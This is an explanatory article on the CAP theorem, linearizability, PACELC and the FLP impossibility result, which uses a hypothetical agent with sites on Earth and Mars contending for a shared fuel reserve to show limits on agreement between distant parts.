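# The CAP theorem, PACELC and the coherence of very large agents

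## Agents spread over distance, and what it means for their parts to agree

A distributed system is a set of computers that work on a common task and share information only by sending messages. Search engines and online shops run on such systems, and since the 1970s computer scientists have studied how far the parts can agree when messages arrive late or never arrive. Their best-known result is the CAP theorem, which states that if the network can lose messages, no system can both answer every request and always answer as a single computer would. Under a later principle, PACELC, systems that keep copies of data in several places also face a trade-off between agreement and speed, even when nothing has failed.

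An agent (anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals) can have the same problem if it is large enough. A signal crosses a human brain in a fraction of a second. If an agent had parts on two planets, one part would need minutes to find out what the other had just done, and some decisions cannot wait that long.

### Sites, replicas and one shared record

A *site*, or node, is one part of a distributed system. It computes locally and learns about other sites only through messages. When several sites hold copies of the same data, each copy is a *replica*. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (Kleppmann, 2015) gives two reasons for keeping replicas: the data stay accessible when a site or a link fails, and users get faster answers from a nearby copy than from a distant one. The drawback is that the copies can come to differ.

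For some data this never happens. Gilbert and Lynch's *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* gives the example of a service that returns π to 100 decimal places, which every site can do correctly without contacting another. The difficulty starts with data that change. The simplest case is a *register*, a single shared value with a read operation that returns it and a write operation that replaces it. Theorists like registers because almost any useful data store can act as one, so anything proved impossible for a register is also impossible for those stores.

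The running example is an agent with one site on Earth and one on Mars. Each site holds a replica of a register that records whether a single fuel reserve is "free" or "taken", and either site can commit the reserve to a mission of its own. The distance between the sites is fixed, and a message takes 10 minutes each way. This delay is realistic, since NASA gives a range of 4 to 24 minutes for its Perseverance rover, depending on where Mars is relative to Earth, and ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* describes an occasion when news from Mars was over 13 minutes old on arrival.

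### Behaving like a single copy

The strictest kind of agreement between replicas is that nobody who uses them can tell there is more than one. Herlihy and Wing defined this condition exactly in *Linearizability*. A run of the system is *linearizable* if each operation can be assigned a single instant between its request and its response, such that all the answers are what one copy would have given had the operations happened at exactly those instants. Gilbert and Lynch use "consistency" in this sense when they prove the CAP theorem, and the word on its own has the same sense here. Kleppmann notes that Fox and Brewer, who first put CAP forward, had a similar condition in mind called one-copy serializability, which covers whole groups of operations and does not require a read to return the latest value.

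Suppose the register starts at "free". At 12:00 the Earth site receives a request to write "taken" and sends the update to Mars. At 12:01 it reports the write as done, without waiting for a reply. The update arrives at 12:10.

| Time | Site | Operation | Answer | Linearizable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 to 12:01 | Earth | write "taken" | done | |
| 12:05 | Mars | read | "free" | no, the read is stale |
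| 12:15 | Mars | read | "taken" | yes |

A *stale read* returns an old value even though a newer write has already finished. The write must take effect before 12:01 and the stale read at 12:05, so a single copy would have returned "taken".

Suppose instead that the Earth site waits for Mars to confirm before it reports "done". The write then lasts from 12:00 to 12:20, and Mars may answer "free" at 12:05, because the write can be treated as taking effect later, for example at 12:10. But waiting is not enough by itself because, as Kleppmann points out, once any read has returned the new value, all later reads must return it too. If a read on Earth at 12:03 returns "taken", a read on Mars at 12:05 must not return "free", even though the write is still under way.

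The formal definition works with *histories*. A history H is the sequence of all requests and responses in the order in which they occurred. One operation precedes another in H, written e₁ <_H e₂, if the response to e₁ comes before the request for e₂; operations that overlap have no order. One may first complete some unfinished operations by adding responses, and then drop the rest. H is linearizable if there is now a history S with the following properties:

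- S runs one operation at a time and obeys the rules of the object (for a register, each read returns the latest write).
- Every process has the same requests and responses, in the same order, in S as in H.
- Whenever e₁ <_H e₂, also e₁ <_S e₂.

In the table, the write of "taken" precedes the 12:05 read in H, so it must also precede that read in S. The read would then return "free" straight after a write of "taken", which breaks the register's rule, so no suitable S exists.

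The third condition makes sense only if "before" has a meaning across both planets. Under relativity, the order of two events depends on the observer's motion if light could not have travelled from one to the other in the time between them. The Earth write and the 12:05 read are such a pair, so all times here are in one frame of reference.

Herlihy and Wing also proved that linearizability is *local*, meaning that a system with many objects is linearizable exactly when each object is linearizable on its own. We can therefore study the fuel record without considering the agent's other records.

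A linearizable register does not, however, stop the agent from committing the same fuel reserve twice, because both sites could legally read "free" and then both write "taken". Preventing this requires a single indivisible operation, "take it if it is free", which Herlihy and Wing's definition also covers (their main example is a queue). The two sites must then agree on which one gets the fuel. This is a form of *consensus*, the problem of getting all sites to adopt the same value, which Gilbert and Lynch note is provably harder than implementing a read/write register. Any limit on the register therefore also applies to claiming the fuel, which may face further limits.

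### Two other meanings of consistency

Database engineers also use "consistency" in another sense. The C in ACID (atomicity, consistency, isolation, durability) concerns transactions, which are groups of operations that succeed or fail as a whole, and it requires that a finished transaction leave the data obeying the database's rules. All Things Distributed's *Eventually Consistent* (2008) gives the example of a transfer between two bank accounts, which must not change their combined total. A programmer's mistake can break such a rule even in a database on one machine with no replicas. A register can also be linearizable and still record the reserve as "free" when the tank is empty, because linearizability guarantees that reads reflect the writes, whether or not the writes made sense.

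*Eventual consistency* does concern replicas, but it is a much weaker promise. If writes stop, every read eventually returns the last value written. The Domain Name System, the internet's directory of site names, works this way. Updates to a name spread gradually through caches until every user sees them. All Things Distributed uses the term *inconsistency window* for the time between an update and the moment when every observer is certain to see it. Message delay, load and the number of replicas determine the window's maximum length when nothing fails. Between Earth and Mars, it cannot be shorter than 10 minutes.

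The stale read at 12:05 does not violate eventual consistency, which does not restrict what a read may return before the replicas converge. How much this matters depends on what the agent does in the meantime. Suppose each site reads "free" from its own replica at 12:00, writes "taken" and commits the fuel. By 12:10 each site has the other's message and both replicas hold "taken", so the records agree, but the two missions still need the same fuel.

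We therefore need to specify what kind of agreement we mean when we use the usual word, "coherence", for an agent whose parts agree. The parts may agree or disagree in their records, goals, actions or experience. In the case just described, the records agree but the actions conflict, and the goals may have been identical from the start.

### Lost messages and slow messages

What a site can find out also depends on what it can assume about time. Gilbert and Lynch use two models in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*.

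In the *asynchronous model* there are no clocks and no limit on how long a message may take. A site can base its decisions only on the messages it has received and on its own computation. Suppose the Mars site asks Earth whether the fuel is free and gets no answer. The network may have lost the question or the reply, or one of them may still be on its way. The Mars site has received nothing in either case, so no program running there can behave differently in the two cases. Waiting longer does not help, because a message can take any amount of time. A clock alone would not help either, because forty minutes of silence is evidence of a loss only if there is a known limit, shorter than forty minutes, on how long the exchange can take.

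Without clocks, it is also hard to tell which event came first. In an asynchronous system, a site's only evidence about order is that a message leaves before it arrives. Nataf and Moses show in *Communication Requirements for Linearizable Registers* that linearizable registers must therefore make extensive use of message chains, in which one message leads to the next and links an earlier event to a later one.

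The *partially synchronous model* adds what is missing. Each site has a timer, and all timers run at the same rate, though they need not show the same time. Every message either arrives within a known time t_msg or never arrives, and a site deals with an incoming message within a known time t_local. A site that has sent a question can then conclude, after a silence of

2 × t_msg + t_local,

that the network has lost a message. With 10 minutes for each crossing and, say, one minute for processing, that comes to 21 minutes. If Mars asks at 12:00 and has heard nothing by 12:21, either the question or the reply has gone missing. The Mars site still has no idea which, or whether Earth has taken the fuel.

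For two planets, the model's assumption about timers is hardly a problem. Ashby and Patla (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Time on Mars with Lunar and Terrestrial Clocks*, calculate that clocks on Mars run faster than clocks on Earth by an average of 477 microseconds a day, or about 7 microseconds over a 21-minute wait. The assumption that delay is limited is more doubtful. The speed of light sets a minimum crossing time, but there is no physical maximum, and a congested relay satellite might hold a message for hours. Designers can make the assumption true by having each site discard whatever arrives too late, so that a slow message counts as lost. This may make little practical difference, since, as Gilbert and Lynch remark, a message that is late enough may as well be lost.

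Here, "partial synchrony" always means the kind with timers and a fixed limit. The term has a second sense in the literature, from work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in the 1980s, in which a network may behave erratically for a while but eventually settles down.

### When an agent counts as very large

An agent's size is better measured by how long signals take to cross it, relative to its processing speed, than in kilometres. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, an essay on planet-sized computers, compares the time a signal needs to cross a system with the time its components need for one processing step. The essay puts this ratio between 0.1 and 10 for a human brain and at about 0.3 for a microprocessor. The two are roughly similar in size by this measure because the chip, though physically smaller, also takes less time per step.

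For questions about decisions, the more useful comparison is with the *deadline*, the latest time at which an action is still of use:

size ratio = signal crossing time ÷ time until the deadline

An agent is *very large* if this ratio is above 1 for some of its decisions. When the Earth–Mars agent plans a mission due in 30 days, the ratio is about 0.0002. If one of its ships has two minutes to avoid a collision, the ratio is 5, and no message from the other planet can affect the outcome. If the ship has 15 minutes, the ratio is 0.67. A message that Earth sends immediately will reach Mars in time, but Mars does not have time to ask Earth a question and receive the answer.

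Bennett (2026), in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, uses a ratio of the same form, x = D/(vθ), where D is the diameter of a system, v the top speed of its signals and θ the time it has to bind the ingredients of one conscious moment. Bennett requires a two-way exchange within that time. If every part must exchange signals directly with every other, the farthest pair needs 2D/v, so x can be at most 1/2. If the parts exchange signals only with a central hub, each round trip covers half the distance and x can be as high as 1. Whether consciousness needs such an exchange is contested, and Bennett presents the result as conditional on it. The same arithmetic applies to any task with a time limit, so whether an agent can complete the exchange in time depends on how its parts are connected as well as on its diameter.

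The faster an agent thinks, the shorter its deadlines can be. For a site that thought a million times faster than a human, a 10-minute crossing would be as long as 19 years are for us, and the site would have a long wait if the next step of its plan depended on the other site. A fast agent therefore becomes "large" at distances that would not trouble a slow one. This applies only when the agent's own pace, or that of equally fast rivals, sets the deadline. Thinking faster does not change an external deadline, such as the close of a launch window.

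Takahashi (2023) argues in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* that distant copies of an agent must replicate any shared information they use to make decisions, and that the CAP theorem, a result from database theory, limits this replication when the copies cannot wait for a failure to clear. Whether a theorem about reads and writes also applies to an agent's goals, actions or experience is an open question at this point, and later sections test it.

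## What the CAP theorem says and how it is proved

The CAP theorem began as a rule of thumb for people who ran large internet services. In *Harvest, yield, and scalable tolerant systems*, Fox and Brewer (1999) wanted such services to degrade gradually when parts failed, instead of stopping altogether. Their Strong CAP Principle, quoted in the blog post *20 years later, what's left of the CAP theorem?*, is that designers can pick at most two of strong consistency, high availability and "partition-resilience", which means surviving a break in communication between replicas. The paper also contains a weak principle that the stronger the guarantees about any two of these properties, the weaker the guarantee about the third.

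Brewer (2000) presented the idea to theorists at the Symposium on Principles of Distributed Computing (PODC) in *Towards Robust Distributed Systems*. One slide stated it as a theorem about "any shared-data system", but the abstract described the talk's ideas as "not (yet) provable principles". They came from experience at Berkeley and at Inktomi, whose search system then handled half of all web searches.

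Brewer treated partial failure as a matter of degree. *Yield* is the fraction of queries that get an answer, and *harvest* is the fraction of the complete data included in the answer. Inktomi spread its data randomly over its machines, so losing one machine reduced harvest by about 1% and did not necessarily reduce yield. In 2002, Gilbert and Lynch proved the theorem that came out of the talk. They defined each property as all-or-nothing rather than a matter of degree, and showed that no system can have all three.

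### Availability and partition tolerance

Gilbert and Lynch, whose name for linearizability is "atomic consistency", took a read/write register as their test case. They defined the other two properties as follows:

- *Availability*: every request that a non-failing site receives must result in a response.
- *Partition tolerance*: the network may lose arbitrarily many messages between sites, and the system must keep its other guarantees anyway.

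During a partition, the network loses every message from one group of sites to another. Gilbert and Lynch point out that any pattern of lost messages amounts to a series of temporary partitions, each separating a sender from a receiver at the moment of the loss, so even one dropped message counts as a partition.

Consistency and availability are guarantees to the system's users, while partition tolerance describes the conditions under which the system must provide them. Gilbert and Lynch remark in their 2012 review of the theorem that partition tolerance can be seen as a statement about the underlying network.

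The service that returns π meets both definitions and is also consistent, no matter how many messages the network loses. The theorem concerns data that users can write, so this service is not a counterexample.

A site that never answers is consistent but not available. It is consistent because it never returns a wrong value, and under linearizability we can drop operations that never finish.

A site that answers every request after exactly a week counts as available, because the definition sets no limit on the wait. Gilbert and Lynch call the definition weak in this respect, but strong in requiring a response to every request even during severe network failures. Kleppmann and others have objected to the missing time limit. Its absence makes the impossibility result more general, because a system that cannot guarantee a correct answer with unlimited time cannot guarantee one by a deadline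 either. But a system that is available in the CAP sense may still answer too late to be useful, for example to a ship with two minutes to avoid a collision.

### The proof of Theorem 1

Theorem 1 states that in the asynchronous model (no clocks, no limit on delay) no algorithm can implement a read/write register that is both available and linearizable in all fair runs, including those in which the network loses messages. A run is *fair* if every site keeps getting turns to compute, so the proof cannot rely on freezing a site.

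The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some algorithm does have both properties.

1. Divide the sites into two non-empty groups, G₁ and G₂. The register starts with the value v₀.
2. In the *write run*, a client asks a site in G₁ to write a different value, v₁. There are no other requests, and the network loses all messages between the groups. The write must finish, because the system is available. The run stops there.
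3. In the *read run*, nobody writes anything. A client asks a site in G₂ to read the register, and the network again loses all messages between the groups. The read must finish too, and it must return v₀, since a single copy would still hold v₀.
4. Now join the two: the write run happens first, and the read run follows. The sites in G₂ receive the same request as in the read run and no messages from G₁, so they behave as they did before and return v₀.
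5. In the joined run, however, the write finished before the read began. A single copy would have returned v₁, so the run is not linearizable, which contradicts the assumption.

Step 4 is the important one. A site can act only on its own state and on what reaches it, and nothing that reaches G₂ depends on whether the write took place. The argument assumes nothing else about the program, so a cleverer program would not help. (Wojciech Golab has since given a different proof, which starts from message delay.)

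We can apply this to the Earth–Mars agent. Suppose the relay between the planets fails at 11:55 and loses all messages. At 12:00 the Earth site receives a request to write "taken". It cannot reach Mars, but it must answer eventually, and at 12:30 it reports the write as done. At 13:00 a client on Mars asks whether the fuel is free.

| | If nobody has written | If Earth has written "taken" |
|---|---|---|
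| Messages that have reached Mars since 11:55 | none | none |
| Request on Mars at 13:00 | read | read |
| Answer a single copy would give | "free" | "taken" |

The Mars site has the same information in both columns but needs to give different answers. It could answer "taken" whenever it hears nothing from Earth. That would prevent it from claiming fuel that Earth has already claimed, but the answer would be wrong in the first column, where no one has written "taken". A wrong "free" can commit the fuel twice, while a wrong "taken" can leave it unused. The theorem rules out avoiding both errors, but the agent can still choose the less harmful one.

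Gilbert and Lynch later gave a version of the proof in which the other group has certainly written a value, but the reader cannot tell whether it was v₁ or v₂. Waiting does not help here either, so the reader must risk a wrong answer or wait forever.

### Without clocks, a slow network is enough

Corollary 1.1 states that no system in the asynchronous model can guarantee both a response in every run and consistency in the runs where every message arrives. This requirement is weaker than consistency in all runs, and it seems reasonable because partitions may be rare.

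Suppose that an algorithm meets this reduced demand. It always responds, so by Theorem 1 it must give a wrong response in some run with lost messages. If we stop that run just after the wrong response, only a finite time has passed, and since there is no limit on delay, every message that has not arrived might still be on its way. We can then continue the run differently, so that all these messages arrive. The network loses nothing in this new run, so the algorithm had to be consistent, but the client already has the wrong response and no later message can change that.

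The relay between Earth and Mars might be congested instead of broken. Earth's update leaves at 12:00 and arrives at 15:00. The Mars site receives its read request at 13:00, waits an hour and answers "free" at 14:00. That answer is stale, although no message was lost. Waiting until 15:00 would have helped this time, but no waiting time is always safe. The Mars site must answer even if the relay is broken, so it has to stop waiting at some point, and the update may arrive after that.

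The corollary therefore depends on the requirement that a site answer even when messages are lost. If a site could assume that no messages are lost, it could wait for the reply, which would eventually arrive. But a site that must also answer during a partition, and cannot detect one, can give an inconsistent answer even when there is no partition.

### What timers and known delays change

Theorem 2 extends the result to the partially synchronous model, in which nodes have timers and message delay has a known limit. A register still cannot be both available and linearizable in every run if the network can lose messages.

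The proof needs one change because the sites in G₂ now have timers and can measure how long the write run lasts. Without timers they could not, so it was enough to put one run after the other. Gilbert and Lynch now start the read run with an idle period at least as long as the whole write run, and then overlay the two runs. While Earth writes, the timer on Mars runs through the idle period. The read request arrives after the write has finished, and the Mars site has measured the same silence as in the run without a write. It can detect that the link is down, but not what Earth did in the meantime.

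Corollary 1.1, however, no longer holds. Its proof needed a run in which the missing messages arrive after the wrong response, no matter how late that response comes. With a known limit on delay, a message that has not arrived by the limit never will, so the model does not allow such a run. A site can then be consistent whenever all messages arrive and still answer when some are lost.

Gilbert and Lynch describe a protocol that does this, in which one site, C, holds the central copy. In this example, C is the Earth site. With the earlier figures of 10 minutes for a crossing and 1 minute for processing, the time-out is 21 minutes.

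- *Read on Mars*: the Mars site sends a question to Earth. If a reply comes within 21 minutes, it returns that value. If not, it returns the best value it has.
- *Write on Mars*: the Mars site sends the new value to Earth. It reports "done" when Earth confirms, or after 21 minutes without a confirmation.

If no message is lost, every operation takes effect when Earth processes it, so the run is linearizable. Stale reads can occur only after a message has actually been lost.

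Known delays thus keep the agent consistent on every day its links work. They also let the Mars site recognize when its own answer may be unreliable. If a read times out, the site can still use the value for minor decisions but refuse to commit the fuel based on it. In the asynchronous model, the site would have no sound basis for deciding when to do this.

However, the warning works in only one direction. Suppose the Mars site writes "taken", receives no reply for 21 minutes and reports "done". The Earth site reads its own central copy, so its reads never time out, and it keeps returning "free" with no sign of trouble. The sites could warn Earth too by exchanging messages at fixed times and treating a missing one as an alarm, but Earth would still detect a break only after some delay.

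The protocol also makes reads on Mars slow. Each takes about 20 minutes even when nothing is wrong, while a read from the local replica would take almost no time. PACELC describes this tradeoff between consistency and latency.

### Recovering after a partition

The time-out protocol allows stale answers during a partition, but on its own it gives no guarantee about what happens afterwards. Gilbert and Lynch therefore define *t-connected consistency*, which limits how long the effects can last. A run has this property if it is linearizable whenever no messages are lost and if, when some are lost, there is a partial order P of the operations such that:

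1. P orders all the writes, and orders every read relative to the writes.
2. Each read returns the value of the write before it in P, or the initial value if there is none.
3. P agrees with the order in which each site received its own requests.
4. If one operation finishes before an interval longer than t in which no messages are lost, and another begins after that interval, then the later operation does not come before the earlier one in P.

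Linearizability would require the fourth condition whenever one operation begins after another has finished, even with no interval between them. Here, the real-time order of operations matters only once the network has worked for long enough.

Suppose the link is down from 12:00 to 18:00. The Mars site receives a write of "taken" at 13:00 and reports at 13:21 that the write is done. At 14:00 a read on Earth returns "free". P may place the Earth read before the Mars write, although the read happened later, because the link was down the whole time between them.

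To do this, Gilbert and Lynch extend the time-out protocol. A site whose write has timed out keeps resending it until C confirms. C numbers the writes consecutively and regularly broadcasts the latest value and its number. When a read times out, the site returns the highest-numbered value it has received from C.

The value of t depends on how often the sites resend and broadcast. Suppose both happen every 5 minutes. After the link returns at 18:00, it may take 5 minutes until Mars next resends its write, 10 minutes for the crossing and 1 minute for Earth to process it. Earth may then take another 5 minutes to broadcast, and the crossing and processing take 11 more:

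t = 5 + 10 + 1 + 5 + 10 + 1 = 32 minutes.

If the link keeps working, reads on both planets will reflect the Mars write from 18:32 at the latest.

As printed, the algorithm does not quite meet the third condition. Suppose the Mars site has accepted a write of "taken" and a client there reads the register at 13:30. The request to Earth times out, and the site returns "free", the last value it had from Earth. P then places the read before the write, even though the site accepted the write first. Each site could avoid this by returning its own latest write until C has confirmed and numbered it.

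The guarantee also does not specify which write wins. C numbers writes in the order they reach it, so if Earth changed the record at 17:00, the Mars write from 13:00 gets a higher number when it arrives later and replaces the newer value. The procedure repairs only the record, so it cannot undo a double commitment of the fuel made during the six-hour break.

### Three ways out

Gilbert and Lynch show that a system can have any two of the three properties, though not all three. The simplest algorithms are useless. A system that ignores all requests is consistent despite any partition, and one that always returns the initial value is always available. Better algorithms exist, and Brewer had already listed real systems with each pair of properties.

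| Property given up | Algorithm | Earth–Mars agent when the link fails | Brewer's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Sites forward requests to one central site and respond only after it replies | Earth continues, Mars waits | distributed databases, majority protocols |
| Partition tolerance | The same, on a network that does not partition | no guarantee | single-site databases, cluster databases |
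| Consistency | Each site answers from what it has, such as a cached copy | both continue, and reads may be stale | web caches, the Domain Name System |

The first two rows use the same program on different networks. The program is always consistent, and it responds to every request as long as the messages get through. A designer who gives up partition tolerance is therefore relying on links that do not fail. That may be reasonable inside one building, but it is harder to justify between planets.

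An agent that gives up availability need not lose it everywhere. In the central scheme, Earth can continue to read and write during a partition, and only Mars has to wait. But if the Earth site fails, Mars can neither read nor write the record, even if every link works.

Attiya, Bar-Noy and Dolev, in *Sharing Memory Robustly in Message-Passing Systems*, show how to keep a register without a central site. Every site holds a copy of the register with a timestamp. A write finishes when a majority of sites have confirmed it. A read collects the copies of a majority, picks the one with the latest timestamp, and sends it to a majority before returning it, so that no later read can return an older value. Any two majorities share at least one site, so a read always finds the latest finished write. The scheme needs no clocks because the timestamps are counters.

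A site that can't reach a majority has to wait, but it never returns a wrong value. Attiya and colleagues explain that it must wait because two smaller groups that could each continue alone would act inconsistently. With two sites, a majority means both, so neither planet could proceed alone, and the Earth–Mars agent would be worse off than with a central copy on Earth. With a third site, perhaps on a space station, any two sites that can exchange messages could keep reading and updating the record, and no particular site would be indispensable.

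### Safety against liveness

Gilbert and Lynch present CAP as one case of a more general conflict between safety and liveness in distributed computing. A *safety* property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and a *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens. Consistency is a safety property because no response may be wrong, and availability is a liveness property because each request must eventually get a response. By the CAP theorem, a register cannot guarantee both on a network that may partition.

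A system violates safety at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. The proof of Corollary 1.1 relies on this when it cuts the run just after the wrong response. A violation of liveness, however, never shows at any particular moment. If the Mars site has not responded for a week, it may still respond tomorrow, and it would then count as having been available all along.

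Availability in CAP requires only that a request eventually get a response, so no finite delay violates it. A deadline turns this requirement into a safety property, because if a response due by 12:15 has not arrived by 12:16, no later response can satisfy it. A very large agent with urgent decisions needs this stricter guarantee.

### A different impossibility: Fischer, Lynch and Paterson

In 1985, seventeen years before the CAP proof, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* showed that no algorithm can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous system if even one process might stop without warning. This famous result, usually called FLP, matters for the fuel reserve because claiming the fuel requires consensus.

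The assumptions about the network are much more favorable than in CAP. Every message arrives eventually, undamaged and exactly once. At most one process stops, but there are no clocks, so the others cannot tell whether a process has stopped or is very slow.

Each process starts with 0 or 1. No two processes may decide on different values, 0 and 1 must both be possible outcomes, and at least one process must eventually decide. The state of the whole system, including messages in transit, is *bivalent* if it could still lead to either decision. The proof shows that the system can remain bivalent forever.

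1. **Some starting state is bivalent.** Suppose instead that the starting values always settle the outcome. Take a start that leads to 0 and change the values one process at a time until you reach a start that leads to 1. Somewhere on the way, two starts differ in the value of a single process p and lead to different outcomes. Now let p stop before it does anything. The remaining processes cannot tell the two starts apart, so they must decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction.

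2. **A bivalent system can process any waiting message and still be bivalent.** Take a message waiting for process p, and suppose that its receipt always settled the outcome, no matter what happened before. There would then be two states, one step apart, such that receiving the message leads to 0 in one and to 1 in the other. If another process takes the step between them, the step and the receipt can happen in either order with the same result, so a state already bound for 0 would lead to 1. If p itself takes the step, let p pause. The others must be able to decide without it, since it might have stopped. But when p resumes, its delayed steps could still lead to 0 or to 1, although the decision has already been made.

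3. **Repeat this forever.** Let the processes take turns, each receiving its oldest waiting message, and use the previous step to keep the system bivalent every time. All messages arrive and all processes keep running, but no process ever decides.

Nothing fails in this endless run, but the algorithm cannot finish because it has to allow for a failure. Similarly, a site in Corollary 1.1 can give a stale answer even when the network loses no messages.

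The endless run requires a very unlucky order of events. Fischer and colleagues stress that their result does not make consensus unsolvable in practice, and suggest more realistic assumptions about timing or a weaker goal, such as deciding with probability 1. Gilbert and Lynch report that in a fully synchronous system, with synchronized clocks and known limits on message delay and computing speed, consensus that survives up to f crashes takes f + 1 rounds of messages. With 10-minute rounds, an agent with five sites would take 30 minutes to reach consensus that survives up to two crashes. If the network is erratic at first but eventually settles, consensus is possible as long as fewer than half of the sites crash.

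Another option is to accept limited disagreement. In *k-set agreement*, the sites may settle on up to k different values. Gilbert and Lynch explain in their review that, without timing assumptions, this is possible exactly when at most k − 1 sites can crash. An agent that has to allow for one crash can therefore guarantee that its sites follow at most two plans, however many sites it has, but it cannot guarantee a single plan.

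### Why neither result implies the other

CAP implies that consensus is impossible when the network can partition, because consensus is harder than implementing a register. FLP is a different result, because it holds even on a network that never loses a message. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe FLP as the more surprising result for this reason.

FLP does not imply CAP either. It concerns consensus, which is harder than implementing a linearizable register, so the register may be possible where consensus is not. With three sites, reliable messages and at most one crash, the register of Attiya and colleagues is linearizable and every working site gets its answers, even without clocks. Consensus is impossible under the same conditions. The register does not contradict Corollary 1.1, which requires a response even when the network loses messages, because the register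 waits if it cannot reach a majority.

Both limits apply to the fuel reserve. Suppose the agent has three sites, its links never lose a message, and messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive. If one site may fail without notice, the others can still keep a linearizable record of whether the fuel is "free" or "taken", but no algorithm guarantees that they will ever agree on who gets it. Known bounds on message delay and computing speed make it possible to guarantee agreement, but the CAP limit remains. By Theorem 2, if the link between Earth and Mars can fail, even the simple record cannot be both always available and always consistent.

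## Common misreadings of CAP and the case against it

Many engineers know CAP by the slogan "consistency, availability, partition tolerance: pick two". The slogan made the idea famous, but people have drawn conclusions from it that Gilbert and Lynch's proof does not support. Some critics accept the proof but object to the theorem because its definitions differ from what engineers mean by the same words.

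### "Pick two"

Designers cannot choose whether their links fail, though the slogan implies that they can choose two properties and give up the third. Kleppmann therefore finds it misleading to say that an algorithm "provides partition tolerance", and prefers to say that it assumes partitions may occur. The Paper Trail's *The CAP FAQ* similarly rewords the theorem to say that a system that may suffer partitions cannot always be both consistent and available.

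The CAP theorem shows that a system cannot always be both consistent and available, because there is some situation in which it must break one of the two guarantees. The theorem doesn't show how often that situation arises, and until it does, a system can be both. Brewer wrote in 2012 that "two of three" had always been misleading, and that he had meant it to open designers' minds to a wider range of systems.

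The pair that leaves out partition tolerance, "CA", causes the most trouble. The University of Washington's lecture notes *The CAP theorem* asks how a CA system differs from a CP one (consistent and partition-tolerant), since both give up availability during a partition. Kleppmann reports one answer from the literature, which is that the majority side of a CP system keeps working, while a CA system may fail catastrophically because its designers assumed that partitions are very rare. This usage calls the system that may collapse "available", even though the "unavailable" one partly keeps working. An algorithm that assumes no partitions gives no guarantees during one, so it might delete data or fail to respond even after the link returns.

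Brewer advised thinking of CA in terms of probability. The label makes sense if a partition is far less likely than other major failures, such as a disaster or several faults at once.

In *You Can't Sacrifice Partition Tolerance*, Coda Hale argued that CA systems do not exist, because they would need a network that never drops a message and machines that never fail. Hale later withdrew the part about machines, but the part about the network still stands. A failed machine is not the same as a partitioned one, since CAP requires responses only from machines that have not failed, and the proof does not need any machine to fail.

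### Sorting systems into CP and AP

Kleppmann (2015) points out in *Please stop calling databases CP or AP* that many systems are neither CP nor AP (available and partition-tolerant), even though ruling out "CA" seems to leave only those two labels. In a common design, one site, the leader, accepts all writes and the others copy them with some delay. If Earth is the leader and Mars answers reads from its own replica, Mars cannot accept writes during a partition, so the record is not available in the CAP sense. Mars can also return stale values, so the record is not consistent either. This may still be a good design for an agent whose Mars site mostly looks things up.

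The CAP label for ZooKeeper, a service that other distributed programs use to coordinate their work, depends on the operation and the settings. People usually call it CP because its writes need a majority of sites. By default, however, a read returns whatever the nearest site holds, which may be out of date. A client can get a linearizable read by sending a "sync" command first, but this is slower. In an optional mode, sites cut off from the majority still answer reads. ZooKeeper is therefore neither CP nor AP by default, CP with "sync", and AP for reads in the optional mode. None of these labels reflects that all its sites apply writes in the same order, which is a much stronger guarantee than many "AP" databases give.

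### Degrees of consistency and availability

Brewer also wrote in 2012 that all three properties are "more continuous than binary". This is a reasonable description of real systems, which can answer 99% of their requests or return data that are a minute old. But the theorem is about guarantees, so a single stale read breaks consistency and a single request that is never answered breaks availability. Kleppmann concludes that Brewer's version is a rule of thumb, too informal to prove or disprove. The Paper Trail adds that anyone who weakens the assumptions has to prove a new impossibility result. CAP therefore does not imply that a small gain in consistency requires a small loss of availability.

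Engineers can adjust consistency and availability by degrees. Gilbert and Lynch describe a toolkit by Yu and Vahdat that lets a program set a limit on how far its data may lag behind, and change this limit as it runs. An airline can sell seats from fairly old data while the plane is almost empty, because a few unseen bookings do no harm. As the plane fills, the airline needs fresher data to avoid overbooking.

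Suppose that Earth broadcasts the fuel record every 5 minutes, that each broadcast takes 10 minutes to reach Mars and 1 minute to process, and that Mars may answer from its replica as long as the latest broadcast it has processed left Earth no more than 60 minutes ago. Mars can then miss eight broadcasts in a row without refusing a read, because the ninth is ready 56 minutes after the last one received left Earth. If the ninth is also lost, Mars has to refuse reads for at least a minute. This system is neither consistent nor available in the CAP sense, because its reads can be stale and it sometimes refuses to answer, but it guarantees that no answer is more than an hour out of date.

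### Giving up consistency while the links work

In the late 2000s, developers of NoSQL databases, which dropped many features of traditional ones, often cited CAP as the reason for settling for eventual consistency. But a system that gives up consistency usually does so even when no link has failed. The University of Washington notes contrast this with systems that give up availability, which usually lose it only during a partition.

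Stonebraker, a database researcher at MIT, considers giving up consistency for availability a bad tradeoff in *Errors in Database Systems, Eventual Consistency, and the CAP Theorem*. Partitions of wide-area networks are rare, and most cut off only a small part of the network, so the designer gives up consistency all the time to keep a few sites available on rare occasions. Stonebraker disclosed ties to four database companies.

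Brooker (2025), in *Why Strong Consistency?*, describes the problems eventual consistency causes programmers. Suppose a program creates a resource and immediately reads its state. If the read goes to a replica that has not received the update, the resource appears not to exist. Programmers get around this by retrying until the resource appears, but the loop never ends if someone has deleted the resource in the meantime. Even after a read succeeds, the next one may fail because it goes to a replica that is further behind. Brooker, who works on databases at Amazon, accepts that eventual consistency has its place but thinks it should not be the default.

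By Corollary 1.1, CAP can justify a stale answer on a working network in the asynchronous model. If message delay has a known limit, the time-out protocol avoids such answers, so CAP does not justify them. Latency may still be a reason to allow them. As Kleppmann notes, designers often let replicas lag behind because messages between distant sites are slow, and PACELC covers this case.

### Availability is not uptime

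Kleppmann's critique also applies to people who read the theorem correctly. Engineers usually measure availability after a system has run for a while, as the share of requests that received a valid response within some time limit. Gilbert and Lynch instead define it as a property of the algorithm, which must guarantee a response in every possible run.

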